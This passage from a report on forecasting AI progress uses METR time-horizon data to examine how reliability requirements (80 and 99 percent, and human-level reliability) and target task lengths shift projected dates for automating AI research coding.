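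The model also included a formula for how ability grows over time, and Moss tried four. If ability grows linearly, horizons grow exponentially, with an estimated doubling time of 4.3 months (95 percent interval 3.7 to 5.1). Ability growth speeds up under the quadratic formula and under the fitted power law, although a power law can also slow down. Under the fourth formula, ability levels off at a ceiling. All four fitted METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

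For 80 percent success, Moss gave separate dates for the typical horizon and the marginal horizon, which refers to a random task of a given length. To see how much the two can differ, suppose an AI has an 80 percent chance of success on a typical one-hour task. A third of one-hour tasks are typical, a third are easier, with odds of success 16 times better, and a third are harder, with odds 16 times worse. The AI succeeds on about 98 percent of the easy tasks and 20 percent of the hard ones. Its average is 66 percent, because the hard tasks lower its success rate by 60 points, while the easy ones can raise it by only 18 before nearing the 100 percent limit. To average 80 percent, the AI would need odds of about 14 to one on a typical task, instead of four to one.

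The two definitions agree when 50 percent success is required, because the easy and hard tasks cancel out, and they diverge as the requirement gets stricter. The size of the gap depends on how much tasks vary in difficulty, and Moss found that they vary a lot. A sizable share were as hard for AIs as typical tasks 22 times as long.

Moss described the gap between the two 80 percent horizons as roughly an order of magnitude, though the post's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet imply a factor of about 26. For the best models in the data, the marginal horizon was around six minutes. Moss thought that sounded short but was willing to believe it, because models often need a few tries to get the details of a request right.

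The table gives Moss's average forecast of when the horizon will reach each target, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. The 125-year target comes from the AI Futures Project's forecast of fully automated coding. The table omits the formula with a ceiling because it almost never reaches either target.

| Target | Growth in ability | 50 percent | 80 percent, typical task | 80 percent, random task |
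|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028–May 2029) | Feb 2029 (Jul 2028–Oct 2029) | Oct 2030 (Dec 2029–Oct 2031) |
| 1 month | Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027–Oct 2028) | Feb 2028 (May 2027–Feb 2029) | Jan 2029 (Dec 2027–Aug 2030) |
| 1 month | Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027–Jan 2029) | Apr 2028 (Aug 2027–Jun 2029) | Jun 2029 (May 2028–Feb 2031) |
| 125 years | Linear | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031–Oct 2033) | Dec 2032 (Oct 2031–Mar 2034) | Aug 2034 (Apr 2033–Feb 2036) |
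| 125 years | Quadratic | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028–Mar 2032) | Feb 2030 (Aug 2028–Jul 2032) | Dec 2030 (Feb 2029–Dec 2033) |
| 125 years | Power law | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028–Jan 2033) | Sep 2030 (Feb 2029–Jun 2033) | Sep 2031 (Sep 2029–Mar 2035) |

These forecasts are older than the running example. Moss's data stopped at GPT-5.2, before METR had measured Opus 4.6.

The linear rows match the delay formula. Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent on a typical task adds five months at both targets, and requiring 80 percent on a random task adds 25 months, even though one target is 1,500 times as long as the other. In the other rows the delay is shorter, and it shrinks as the target gets longer, because later doublings take less time. With quadratic growth, the random-task requirement adds 14 months for the one-month target and 12 months for the 125-year target.

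Moss wrote that the order-of-magnitude gap changes timelines by no more than about a year, since it is only a level shift. That is roughly true if growth speeds up, because choosing a random task over a typical one then adds 10 to 14 months, but it adds 20 months if growth is linear. Moss also warned that all the intervals are too narrow, because the model treats the human time for each task as exactly known.

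### How much of the gap is noise?

In the discussion under the post, Kwa and Barry argued that METR's own 80 percent horizons are close to marginal ones. Moss doubted this, because a marginal horizon requires explicitly averaging over tasks of different difficulty, which METR doesn't do.

The disagreement changes the estimated delay. The AI that Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50 percent horizon of about five hours. If horizons double every 4.3 months, METR's 80 percent horizon of 42 minutes implies that requiring 80 percent success delays the date by 12 months. Moss's marginal horizon of five minutes implies a delay of 25 months, and Moss's typical horizon of about 110 minutes implies six months.

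Kwa argued that METR's 80 percent horizon should, if anything, be too low. Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length flatten METR's curves, and so does noise in its human times. The differences in difficulty belong in a horizon for randomly chosen tasks, but the noise is measurement error. Removing that error should make the curves steeper and raise the 80 percent horizon, yet Moss's marginal horizon was far below METR's.

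Barry's own Bayesian model fitted Kwa's expectation better. Its 80 percent horizons for recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's, which would cut the 12-month delay to about eight months. Part of that increase may come from how Barry selected the data, since the model's 50 percent horizons were often somewhat longer too. Most of the differences were also within the margin of error.

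Barry suspected that the two Bayesian models disagreed because of the tasks whose human times were only estimates. Moss treated those tasks like the rest, while Barry handled them separately and calculated horizons only from tasks with measured times. Moss agreed that this could explain the shorter marginal horizons, but thought the public data, with one time per task, contained too little information to settle the question. Moss also thought that estimates of 80 percent horizons depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

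In a March note for METR, Barry tried to measure the noise. Where several people had completed the same task, about 80 percent of individual times were within a factor of three of the task's estimated true length. About 80 percent of the researchers' guesses were within a factor of four. Nobody can remove this noise directly, so Barry added more, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise.

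For Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the 50 percent horizon on METR's standard curve from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80 percent horizon from 70 minutes to 76. The ratio between them fell from 10 to 6. Three other curves, including the one with a shared slope, gave ratios between 5 and 5.5 after the same correction, so much of the disagreement between curves disappeared. The correction is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the effect on the 50 percent horizon ranged from none to a 150 percent increase.

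With the corrected horizons, the delay in the running example is 9 or 10 months instead of 13. It shrinks almost entirely because the 50 percent date moves from spring to late summer 2027. The 80 percent date stays in late spring or early summer 2028 on all four curves.

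## What if the work needs 99 percent success, or human reliability?

An 80 percent success rate is too low for some work. Thomas Kwa of METR wrote that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, because failures are costly and results are hard to check. Nobody has measured a time horizon at that level. Forecasters have to infer it from the shape of the success curve, and curves that are similar at 50 percent can differ widely at 99 percent.

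### A constant chance of failing

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest curve. Suppose a long task is a chain of steps, any of which can ruin the whole, and an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, counted in human time. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, much as radioactive material decays, and its 50 percent horizon is its half-life:

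> p = (1/2)^(t/h)

An agent with even odds of completing a day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work, because it has to get through both days. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any reliability level:

> horizon at success rate p = h × ln(1/p) ÷ ln 2

The formula puts the 80 percent horizon at about a third of the 50 percent horizon, the 90 percent horizon at a seventh, and the 99 percent horizon at a seventieth. Each additional nine (99.9 percent, 99.99 percent) divides the horizon by ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15.

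Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fit about as well as METR's logistic curves, with one free parameter instead of two. Under this model, if the chance of failing per minute halves every seven months, the horizon at every reliability level doubles every seven months. A stricter reliability requirement therefore delays a milestone by a fixed amount of time but doesn't change the growth rate. At that pace, Ord estimated that a milestone reached at 50 percent reliability would be reached at 80 percent about one year later, at 90 percent two years later, at 99 percent four years later and at 99.9 percent six years later. With the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal gave for recent models, 99 percent comes 22 months after 50 percent, and each additional nine, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, takes another year.

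A good fit doesn't show that tasks are chains of steps, because a different model explains the data about as well. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats each attempt as a contest between the agent and the task, like a chess game between two rated players. If the agent's strength is *h* and the task's is *t*, the agent wins with probability h/(h + t). This is METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1, so the 99 percent horizon is 1/99 of the 50 percent horizon.

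### When the hazard changes along the way

The chance of failing in the next minute, for an agent that hasn't failed yet, is called the hazard. Gus Hamilton (2026) doubted that it would stay constant, since hazards in biology rarely do. People are more likely to die in infancy than in the years that follow, for example. Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, *k*, for how the hazard changes. In terms of the 50 percent horizon, the curve is:

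> p = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's model. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every AI (between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models) and about 0.37 for humans. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but their *k* was no closer to the human value.

Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). AIs do better than the earlier model implied on tasks longer than their 50 percent horizon, and worse on shorter ones, so tasks must be even shorter for AIs to complete them with high reliability. With a *k* of 0.6, the 99 percent horizon is about 1,200 times shorter than the 50 percent horizon, compared with 69 times under a constant hazard rate.

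Hamilton took the low values of *k* to mean that agents become less likely to fail the longer they survive. The fit can't establish this, because it uses only the final result of each attempt, not when it went wrong. Ord had already described another way to get the same curve. If each task has a constant risk of failure per minute, but that risk is higher for some tasks than others, the average success rate falls quickly at first, as agents fail the riskier tasks, and then more slowly.

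METR's data don't show whether the Weibull or the logistic curve is better either. Hamilton found that each fitted better for seven of the 14 models, and that the logistic fitted slightly better when all the models were fitted together. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Barry compared curves and found that they predicted unseen tasks about equally well. Yet by Ord's reading of Hamilton's results, the Weibull's 99 percent horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull as the more plausible mechanism, but called 99 percent horizons "deeply uncertain".

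### The delay in months

The choice between a logistic curve and Ord's constant-hazard curve has a small effect on the extrapolated date. A logistic curve with a slope (β) of 1.22 has the same 50 and 80 percent horizons as Ord's. At 99 percent, the logistic horizon is 43 times shorter than the 50 percent horizon, and Ord's is 69 times shorter. That difference is 0.7 doublings, or two to five months, depending on whether progress follows the current or the long-run rate.

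The steepness of the curve matters much more:

| Success curve | 50 percent horizon ÷ 99 percent horizon | Extra doublings | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, β = 1.22 | 43 | 5.4 | 20 months | 38 months |
| Constant hazard | 69 | 6.1 | 22 months | 43 months |
| Logistic, β = 0.86 | 210 | 7.7 | 28 months | 54 months |
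| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1,200 | 10.2 | 37 months | 71 months |
| Logistic, β = 0.6 | 2,100 | 11.0 | 40 months | 77 months |

The delay from 50 to 99 percent is 3.3 times the delay from 50 to 80 percent on any logistic curve, and 3.7 times on any Weibull curve, including Ord's. Any error in the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons therefore more than triples by 99 percent. For the gaps METR has measured, a logistic and a Weibull curve with the same 50 and 80 percent horizons would differ by a factor of only two or three at 99 percent, so the fits behind Ord's factor of 20 must already differ somewhat at lower reliability levels.

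METR's standard logistic curve implies a 99 percent horizon of about 20 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6. The Weibull fit in METR's comparison implies about eight seconds, and the logistic with a shared slope implies about two minutes. A constant hazard, starting from the same 12-hour horizon at 50 percent, implies ten minutes. If horizons double every four months, the 50 percent horizon reaches a work-month in spring 2027. The 99 percent horizon reaches it in mid-2029 under a constant hazard, early 2030 with the shared slope, early 2031 on the standard curve and mid-2031 on the Weibull.

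These dates assume that the curve keeps its shape as AIs improve and that it holds for very short tasks. Barry gave some curves a ceiling of 99.5 percent success. Those curves have no 99.9 percent horizon, and further doublings don't create one, so an AI company would have to raise the ceiling to reach that reliability.

### Why METR can't measure a 99 percent horizon

Kwa estimated that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. A calculation supports this estimate. An AI that fails 1 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row, so it could easily look perfect on a much smaller set. Even METR's enlarged suite of January 2026 had only 228 tasks. If each band covered one doubling in length, covering the range from METR's shortest tasks to its longest would take about 5,000 tasks.

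The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2 percent of them are broken or unfair, even a perfect AI scores 98 percent, and METR points out that every model's 99 percent horizon would then be measured as zero.

Testing for higher reliability takes still more data. Hamilton estimated that distinguishing failure rates of around one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. It would be easiest to collect that many results on short, easy tasks, but these may differ in kind from long ones, so near-perfect results on them might not carry over.

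Another problem is that a strong model's 99 percent horizon can fall in the flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where a small change in an AI's ability moves its horizon by a large factor. For example, an AI with a 50 percent horizon of a 40-hour work-week and a slope of 0.86 has a 99 percent horizon of about 11 minutes.

A recent Google benchmark shows how hard it is to get rid of faulty tasks, even when the tasks take only about a minute. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that most people find easy and that some AI had failed. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. After the researchers dropped questions that too many people got wrong, 251 sets of near-identical questions remained. An audit then removed 115 sets for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference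 answers or variants that changed the task. When another AI checked the wrong answers on the final benchmark, it flagged about 3 percent of them as possibly right, which is 0.3 percent of all answers. That is low enough for comparing today's models, but it would make up almost a third of the 1 percent of failures that a 99 percent standard allows.

### Asking the same question again

The final benchmark has 544 questions in 136 sets of four variants. Kelly and colleagues ran each of 18 models six times on every question. From these runs they calculated how often a single try is right, how often at least one of four tries is right, and how often all four are right. Their strictest measure requires four correct tries on each of the four variants, so one mistake in 16 tries fails the set.

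| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries across a set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra nearly always answers a question correctly on all four tries or on none, so its success rate on a single try is almost the same as its rate of getting all four right or at least one right. If each try had an independent 97.8 percent chance of success, all four would be right about 91.5 percent of the time, and at least one would be right practically always. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, is much less consistent from one try to the next. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in getting all four right came from questions that a model never got right, and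 half from questions that it sometimes did.

It is hard to predict which questions a model will fail. In most sets where one of the 12 best models made any mistakes, it made them on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. In one set on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though the researchers had checked that it had the same logic as the others. A company that tests an AI on one version of a job could therefore miss the version it fails, which is also why Kwa asks for highly varied tasks.

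The researchers deliberately kept questions that models had failed, so these scores don't estimate how often AIs fail at minute-long tasks in general. Also, 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, while METR's tasks are mostly software work. On mathematical and algorithmic questions, Astra passed 98.3 percent of sets on the strictest measure.

Extra computing can also improve consistency. When Kelly and colleagues let Gemini 4 Carbon reason at high instead of low effort, its strict score rose from 55 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67 to 70 percent on vision questions. A forecaster who needs high reliability therefore has to specify how much computing the AI may use and what kind of work it will do.

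### Comparing AIs with people

People fail too, so a fixed percentage may be the wrong standard. Four people tried one question from each set in Google's benchmark, with no tools except something to write on. They answered 90.8 percent correctly, even though the researchers had already dropped questions that fewer than three of the four could solve. All four were right on 63 percent of the questions. The people did best on images and worst on mathematics and language, while the models did the opposite. The best models beat a typical unaided person overall, but they still make mistakes on images that few people make.

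METR's human testers were also far from 99 percent reliable. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post from early 2026, uses METR's fitted success curve for humans, which gives them a 50 percent horizon of 98 minutes and a 22 percent success rate on 16-hour tasks. Extended to shorter tasks, the curve gives an 80 percent horizon of about eight minutes and a 99 percent horizon of under two seconds. Taken literally, this means professionals can't even identify a file with 99 percent reliability, so these curves are a poor guide to high reliability. Research on human error that METR cites puts the failure rate on trivial tasks at 0.5 to 1 percent.

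But human success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. Ord noticed that METR's testers succeeded about 50 percent of the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20 percent of the time at 12 hours. A constant hazard would have given 0.4 percent at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6 percent because it halves the rate with each doubling of length instead of squaring it.) People may be better at recovering from their mistakes. As Ord pointed out, the flatter curve may also come from averaging over testers of different skill, so it isn't clear that any one person's success falls this slowly.

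The post proposes to measure an AI by the task length at which its success curve crosses the human one. In this report's notation, with a subscript *H* for humans, the crossing point is:

> log(crossover) = (β log h − β_H log h_H) ÷ (β − β_H)

GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 137 minutes, and its success rate fell more steeply with task length than that of METR's human testers. It was more reliable than the testers on tasks shorter than about four and a half hours, and less reliable on longer ones.

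The crossover length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50 percent horizon over the same period. Extending both trends, the author expected the crossover to reach one month in December 2026 and the 50 percent horizon to reach it in November 2030. This seems to be a calendar month of about 730 hours, because the post gives humans a 3 percent chance of success at one month, whereas the human curve gives about 7 percent at 167 hours. A 167-hour work-month would make the crossover date about four months earlier and the 50 percent date more than a year earlier.

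The author also asked when AIs would beat people at tasks of every length. On an exponential trend this never happens, because the crossover length stays finite. The author therefore fitted a hyperbolic trend, a form of superexponential growth that reaches infinity on a definite date. It matched the crossover data much better than an exponential did, but the author warned that this result depended heavily on which models were included.

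METR has said that its testers had too little incentive to finish long tasks, so the author repeated the forecast with better-motivated people:

| Human success rate on 16-hour tasks | AIs beat humans at every length |
|---|---|
| 22 percent (METR's testers) | September 2026 |
| 50 percent | December 2026 |
| 80 percent | April 2027 |

The dates move by only seven and a half months, but the crossover lengths behind them are much less stable. In an addendum, the author applied the method to Claude Opus 4.5, whose curve was almost as flat as the human one. The two curves crossed at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. Assuming that people could do half of the 16-hour tasks lowered the crossover to 36 minutes. The author warned against taking the larger number literally, because the formula divides by the difference between the slopes, which was close to zero.

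The formula can also give a model a higher crossover when the model gets worse at short tasks. Suppose GPT-5 kept its 50 percent horizon of 137 minutes but its curve became flatter, with the slope falling from 0.58 to 0.45 in the post's units (the human slope is 0.39). It would do worse on every task shorter than 137 minutes, yet its crossover would rise from four and a half hours to 20. A few failures on trivial tasks can flatten a curve this way, as in Barry's test with Opus 4.6, so the 1.9-month doubling time may partly reflect noise in the slopes. The author acknowledged that the slopes were noisy, and found that AIs would match the human slope around 2029 if the slope trend alone were extended.

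The idea behind the measure doesn't depend on that formula. Someone who wants to replace a worker needs to know how well that worker would do with the same time and instructions. To find this out for long tasks, METR would need new data from people who know the project and have a good reason to finish.

### When a second try is enough

High reliability on a single try matters less if failures are harmless and easy to spot. Suppose an AI succeeds half the time, its attempts are independent, and an easy test always identifies a good result. It then has a 99.2 percent chance of at least one success in seven tries. An AI that succeeds 80 percent of the time has the same chance in three. Mathematical proofs that a computer can check nearly meet these conditions, and Kelly and colleagues contrast AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem with the elementary mistakes that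 models still make. For such work, the relevant horizon may be close to the 50 percent one.

Often, though, the attempts aren't independent. Four attempts raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score on Google's benchmark by only a tenth of a point. GPT-6 Luna reached 85.4 percent, when independent attempts would have given it 99.6. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 always failed about a third of those around its 50 percent horizon, so even unlimited retries would probably leave its success rate near two-thirds.

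The check also has to be accurate. If an AI succeeds 80 percent of the time, a checker that approves every good result must catch 96 percent of the bad ones for 99 percent of the approved results to be right. If the AI succeeds only half the time, the checker must catch 99 percent of them. Most of the reliability requirement then falls on the checker. METR can score its tasks automatically, but many jobs have no such test, and checking the result may take a person almost as long as doing the work. Retries don't help when the first failure does the damage, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file or pays the wrong person.

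Checking at intermediate stages can help more than checking only at the end, depending on which success curve is right. If a task is at an AI's 50 percent horizon, tries are independent and the check is perfect, one retry of the whole task raises the success rate to 75 percent. The alternative is to divide the task into ten equal parts and allow one retry of each. With a constant hazard, the AI passes each part 93 percent of the time on a single try, and the retries raise the success rate for the whole task to 96 percent. On a Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.6, the AI passes a task of that length only 84 percent of the time, so if each part is like a separate short task, the success rate for the whole is 77 percent. Dividing the work is then hardly better than retrying the whole task, because each part has the high risk of failure that this curve gives short tasks.

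An AI with twice the time horizon might need human help half as often, but METR expects its failures to be more complicated, so each one would take more work to fix. Each doubling of the time horizon would then reduce the remaining human work by less than half.

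## How long a task must AI complete to count as transformative?

Besides a reliability level, a forecaster has to choose a target task length. Forecasters who start from METR's data have chosen targets ranging from one month of work to more than a century. Eli Lifland, who helped make several of these forecasts, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that people "disagree wildly" about how capable an AI must be to automate coding.

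### METR's work-month

METR had two reasons for choosing 167 hours. One comes from the idea of a "one-month AGI", an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people on any task when those people have a month to do it. Such an AI would be better than humans at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. The other reason is that new employees start to be useful after about a month. An AI with a one-month horizon might be able to get to know a company's code and people as a new hire does, and then do work that depends on that knowledge.

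The first reason doesn't quite fit METR's data, because a one-month AGI needs a one-month horizon on every kind of task, and METR measured only software and research tasks. METR acknowledged this, but pointed out that AI's abilities in different areas have tended to improve together. It also said only that it could not rule out that an AI able to do one-month tasks, even at 50 percent reliability, would transform society.

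### Two requirements for a superhuman coder

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which an AI company automates its coding in 2027 and has superintelligent AI about a year later. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explained in *Timelines Forecast* how they estimated when coding would be automated.

Their milestone is the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 of these agents for every human research engineer, using 5 percent of its computing budget. The definition doesn't include deciding which experiments to run.

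The horizon requirement leaves out both factors of 30. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic first asked what horizon an AI would need to replace all the company's programmers at human speed and cost, then added a median of four months for making it faster and cheaper. Jurkovic's median answer was about 1.5 work-months, with an 80 percent interval from 16 hours to two work-years. Lifland's was 10 work-years, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years. Their work-month is 160 hours, slightly shorter than METR's.

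Both requirements call for 80 percent reliability. Lifland started by requiring the AI to finish a task at least as quickly as a person. METR's task lengths come from the people who succeeded, so an AI exactly as good as those people would match their times on only about half its attempts, and a success rate a little under 50 percent might be enough. But AIs are more uneven than people. Lifland guessed that an AI with a 40 percent success rate would reach only 45 to 50 percent with ten times as long, so a company might need such an AI to succeed at least 90 percent of the time. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to be less uneven and settled on 80 percent, partly because METR already published horizons at that level.

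The forecasters didn't put a range on the reliability level because any change in it is equivalent to a change in the target. If the 50 percent horizon is five times as long as the 80 percent one, as in METR's 2025 paper, then 1.5 work-months at 80 percent is equivalent to 7.5 work-months at 50 percent. Jurkovic's target is therefore almost three doublings beyond METR's, although the two sound similar.

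Jurkovic gave two reasons for a short target. First, METR's human testers had a 50 percent horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AIs might beat people at many coding tasks well before their own horizon reaches a month. Second, an AI with a one-month horizon, as METR defines it, could probably automate large parts of AI research with a little help from colleagues. The first reason now looks weak, because METR's testers had little incentive to finish long tasks and the best models passed 90 minutes in 2025 without making programmers unnecessary. In the AXRP interview, Lifland guessed that Anthropic's research staff was still growing about threefold a year.

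### Do long projects break into shorter parts?

The more general argument for a short target is that people rarely do very long tasks. A company may spend a hundred work-years on a program, but each engineer works on pieces that take days or weeks, and tests them before other pieces depend on them. An AI that can do the pieces may not need a horizon as long as the project.

How reliably an AI can complete a long project by dividing it into shorter parts depends on the testing. Suppose a one-year project divides into 12 one-month parts, and an AI has an 80 percent chance of completing each part. If nobody checks the parts and a single failure ruins the project, the AI completes only 7 percent of such projects. If a test catches every failure and the AI gets one independent retry at each part, it completes 61 percent. With two retries, it completes 91 percent. So where code is easy to test,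 an AI with a one-month horizon could complete much longer projects.

Somebody still has to divide up the project and notice when the plan is wrong. METR doesn't count a collection of separate jobs as one long task, so the tasks that are long on its scale don't divide cleanly. Lifland listed breaking down a problem among the skills that long tasks demand, along with noticing mistakes, judging progress and changing approach. If human engineers do all that, an AI with a one-month horizon might write nearly all the code while the company still depends on its engineers. That would be a large change, but it wouldn't meet a milestone that requires replacing them.

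### Six months of real work, ten years on a benchmark

Lifland started from a length much closer to Jurkovic's. Lifland thought an AI would need a horizon of six months on real work at an AI company, measured by how long the tasks take the best people working under strong incentives. An AI that could do six-month tasks fairly consistently should be able to automate large coding projects, while a horizon under a week seemed very unlikely to be enough.

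METR's trend measures time horizons on METR's own tasks rather than on real work, so Lifland had to convert one to the other. Lifland estimated that by the time an AI could do six months of real work, it would have a ten-year horizon on an extended version of HCAST, METR's main task collection. The table compares the two estimates, and its last row shows how much the conversion delays the date if horizons double every 4.5 months, the forecasters' median at the time.

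| | Low end of 80 percent interval | Median | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon needed on real work | 1 week | 6 months | 12 years |
| Horizon needed on extended HCAST | 1 month | 10 years | 1,200 years |
| Ratio | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| Added delay | 9 months | 19 months | 30 months |

The main reason for raising the requirement is that benchmark tasks are cleaner than real work. Lifland thought the most important difference was probably feedback. An AI can often find out how well it is doing on a benchmark, but a real project may offer no quick way to tell.

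Another reason is that METR's testers were slower than the people an AI would replace. They were competent, but they weren't the best engineers or always experts in the task, and they started without any context, so tasks looked longer than they would be for a company's own staff. In METR's small comparison, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. That alone could explain much of the factor of 20, but Lifland expected context to matter less on long tasks, because a newcomer would have time to learn the project.

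On the other hand, some of METR's scoring is less forgiving than real life, which makes the benchmark harder than the work it represents. Lifland used his judgment to weigh these considerations, and defended the 1,200-year figure by saying that the gap between HCAST and the real world could plausibly be very big.

Lifland and Jurkovic also used a second method, which Lifland trusted more. It sets the target task length at about one month for tidy software projects with clear instructions and tests, then adds time to the forecast for each way in which real work is harder: larger codebases, missing feedback, several connected projects, specialised knowledge and anything the forecasters had overlooked. Jurkovic's median estimates for these additions total 11 months of progress at the 2024 rate, and Lifland's total 18. Those of professional forecasters at FutureSearch total 48, including 18 for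 missing feedback. (Adding medians understates the total somewhat, since each estimate has a long upper tail.) In the first method, going from one month to ten years on the extended benchmark takes 31 months at 4.5 months per doubling.

Some evidence from 2026 supports setting a long target for benchmark-like tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that by March 2026 public models had a 50 percent horizon of between a month and several years on one class of easy-to-check software tasks. The estimate assumes good scaffolding and a budget similar to what a human would cost. Claude, for example, wrote a C compiler almost entirely on its own. If a month on benchmark-like tasks were enough, AI companies should have been close to automating all their coding by then, but the AI Futures Project still expected that to take at least two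 more years. This makes METR's target of one month at 50 percent reliability look too short to represent full automation, though it doesn't refute Jurkovic's target of 1.5 months at 80 percent.

### The Automated Coder

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project made an easier milestone its main target for coding. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. An AI meets the definition if a present-day company with no human coders, spending 5 percent of its computing on running the AI, would make progress as fast as the same company with its human coders and no AI.

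Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, describe this more simply as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The engineers may still be useful then, since a company with both could be faster than one with only the AI. The definition also doesn't require the AI to be 30 times faster than a person.

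Lifland's median requirement for this milestone was about 125 work-years, again at 80 percent reliability, which is more than 12 times the ten years in the earlier forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, used the same model and milestone but required three work-years. The two requirements are 5.4 doublings apart, or nearly two years at four months per doubling. Kokotajlo was unsure about his number, and wondered in December whether one-month tasks at 80 percent reliability would be enough or whether 100-year tasks would be needed.

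In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered the requirement from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. If the doubling time stays constant, this cut removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at Kokotajlo's new estimate of four months per doubling. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved much further, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The faster trend probably explains most of the difference, since Kokotajlo had previously estimated a doubling time of 5.5 months. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo and colleagues report no change in Lifland's requirement.

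Opus 4.6 therefore brought Kokotajlo's date forward in two ways, by raising the measured trend and by lowering the target. If a model with an 80 percent horizon of about an hour is more useful than forecasters expected, they have some reason to think that full automation needs a shorter horizon too, so this isn't necessarily double counting. But they had no measurement for converting the model's usefulness into a number of years, and a less impressed forecaster could reasonably have stayed at three years.

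### Inferring the target from present speed-ups

Thomas Kwa of METR looked for a less subjective way to set the target. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa objected that the AI Futures Model was too sensitive to assumptions about time horizons and suggested relying more on coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. In the discussion of that note, Kwa used uplift to estimate the time horizon needed for full automation.

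Kwa started from an uplift of 1.6 at the beginning of 2026, which was then listed as the AI Futures Model's median. In a simple model where AI automates some of the work and people do the rest, the uplift is one divided by the share left to people, so an uplift of 1.6 means people still do 62.5 percent of the work and AI has automated 37.5 percent. Kwa assumed AI had automated at most 20 percent a year earlier.

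Kwa next assumed that automation follows an S-shaped curve, like METR's success curves. The ratio of automated to remaining work had risen from 0.25 to 0.6 over the year, a factor of 2.4, while time horizons had grown about eightfold. At 95 percent automation the ratio is 19, about 32 times 0.6. Getting there takes almost four more 2.4-fold increases, and the horizon grows eightfold with each one, or about 3,700-fold in all. Kwa calculated a horizon of 14 years.

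Kwa presented this as evidence against Lifland's 125-year requirement. The AI Futures Model had put the Automated Coder in 2049, assuming time-horizon growth never speeds up, and Kwa thought the lower requirement should move that date to before about 2045.

Kwa's 14 work-years and Lifland's 125 may not be directly comparable, because Kwa's figure appears to be a horizon at 50 percent reliability, while Lifland's is at 80 percent. If 14 work-years is 3,700 times the starting horizon, the starting horizon was just under eight hours. The best models had roughly that horizon at 50 percent reliability, but their 80 percent horizons were under an hour or not much more. If 50 percent horizons are five times as long as 80 percent horizons, Kwa's estimate becomes about three work-years at 80 percent, the same as Kokotajlo's requirement before the April cut.

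The result also depends heavily on the inputs. One of the AI Futures Model's creators pointed out that the uplift estimate should have been 1.8, not 1.6, which shortens the horizon from 14 work-years to about one. With an uplift of 1.6, the horizon is nearly 800 years if AI had already automated 25 percent of the work in early 2025, but about three months if it had automated only 10 percent. Nobody had measured uplift well enough to choose between these values. The same critic doubted that the S-shaped curve was the right form, and Kwa agreed that the method needed better data.

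### The dates

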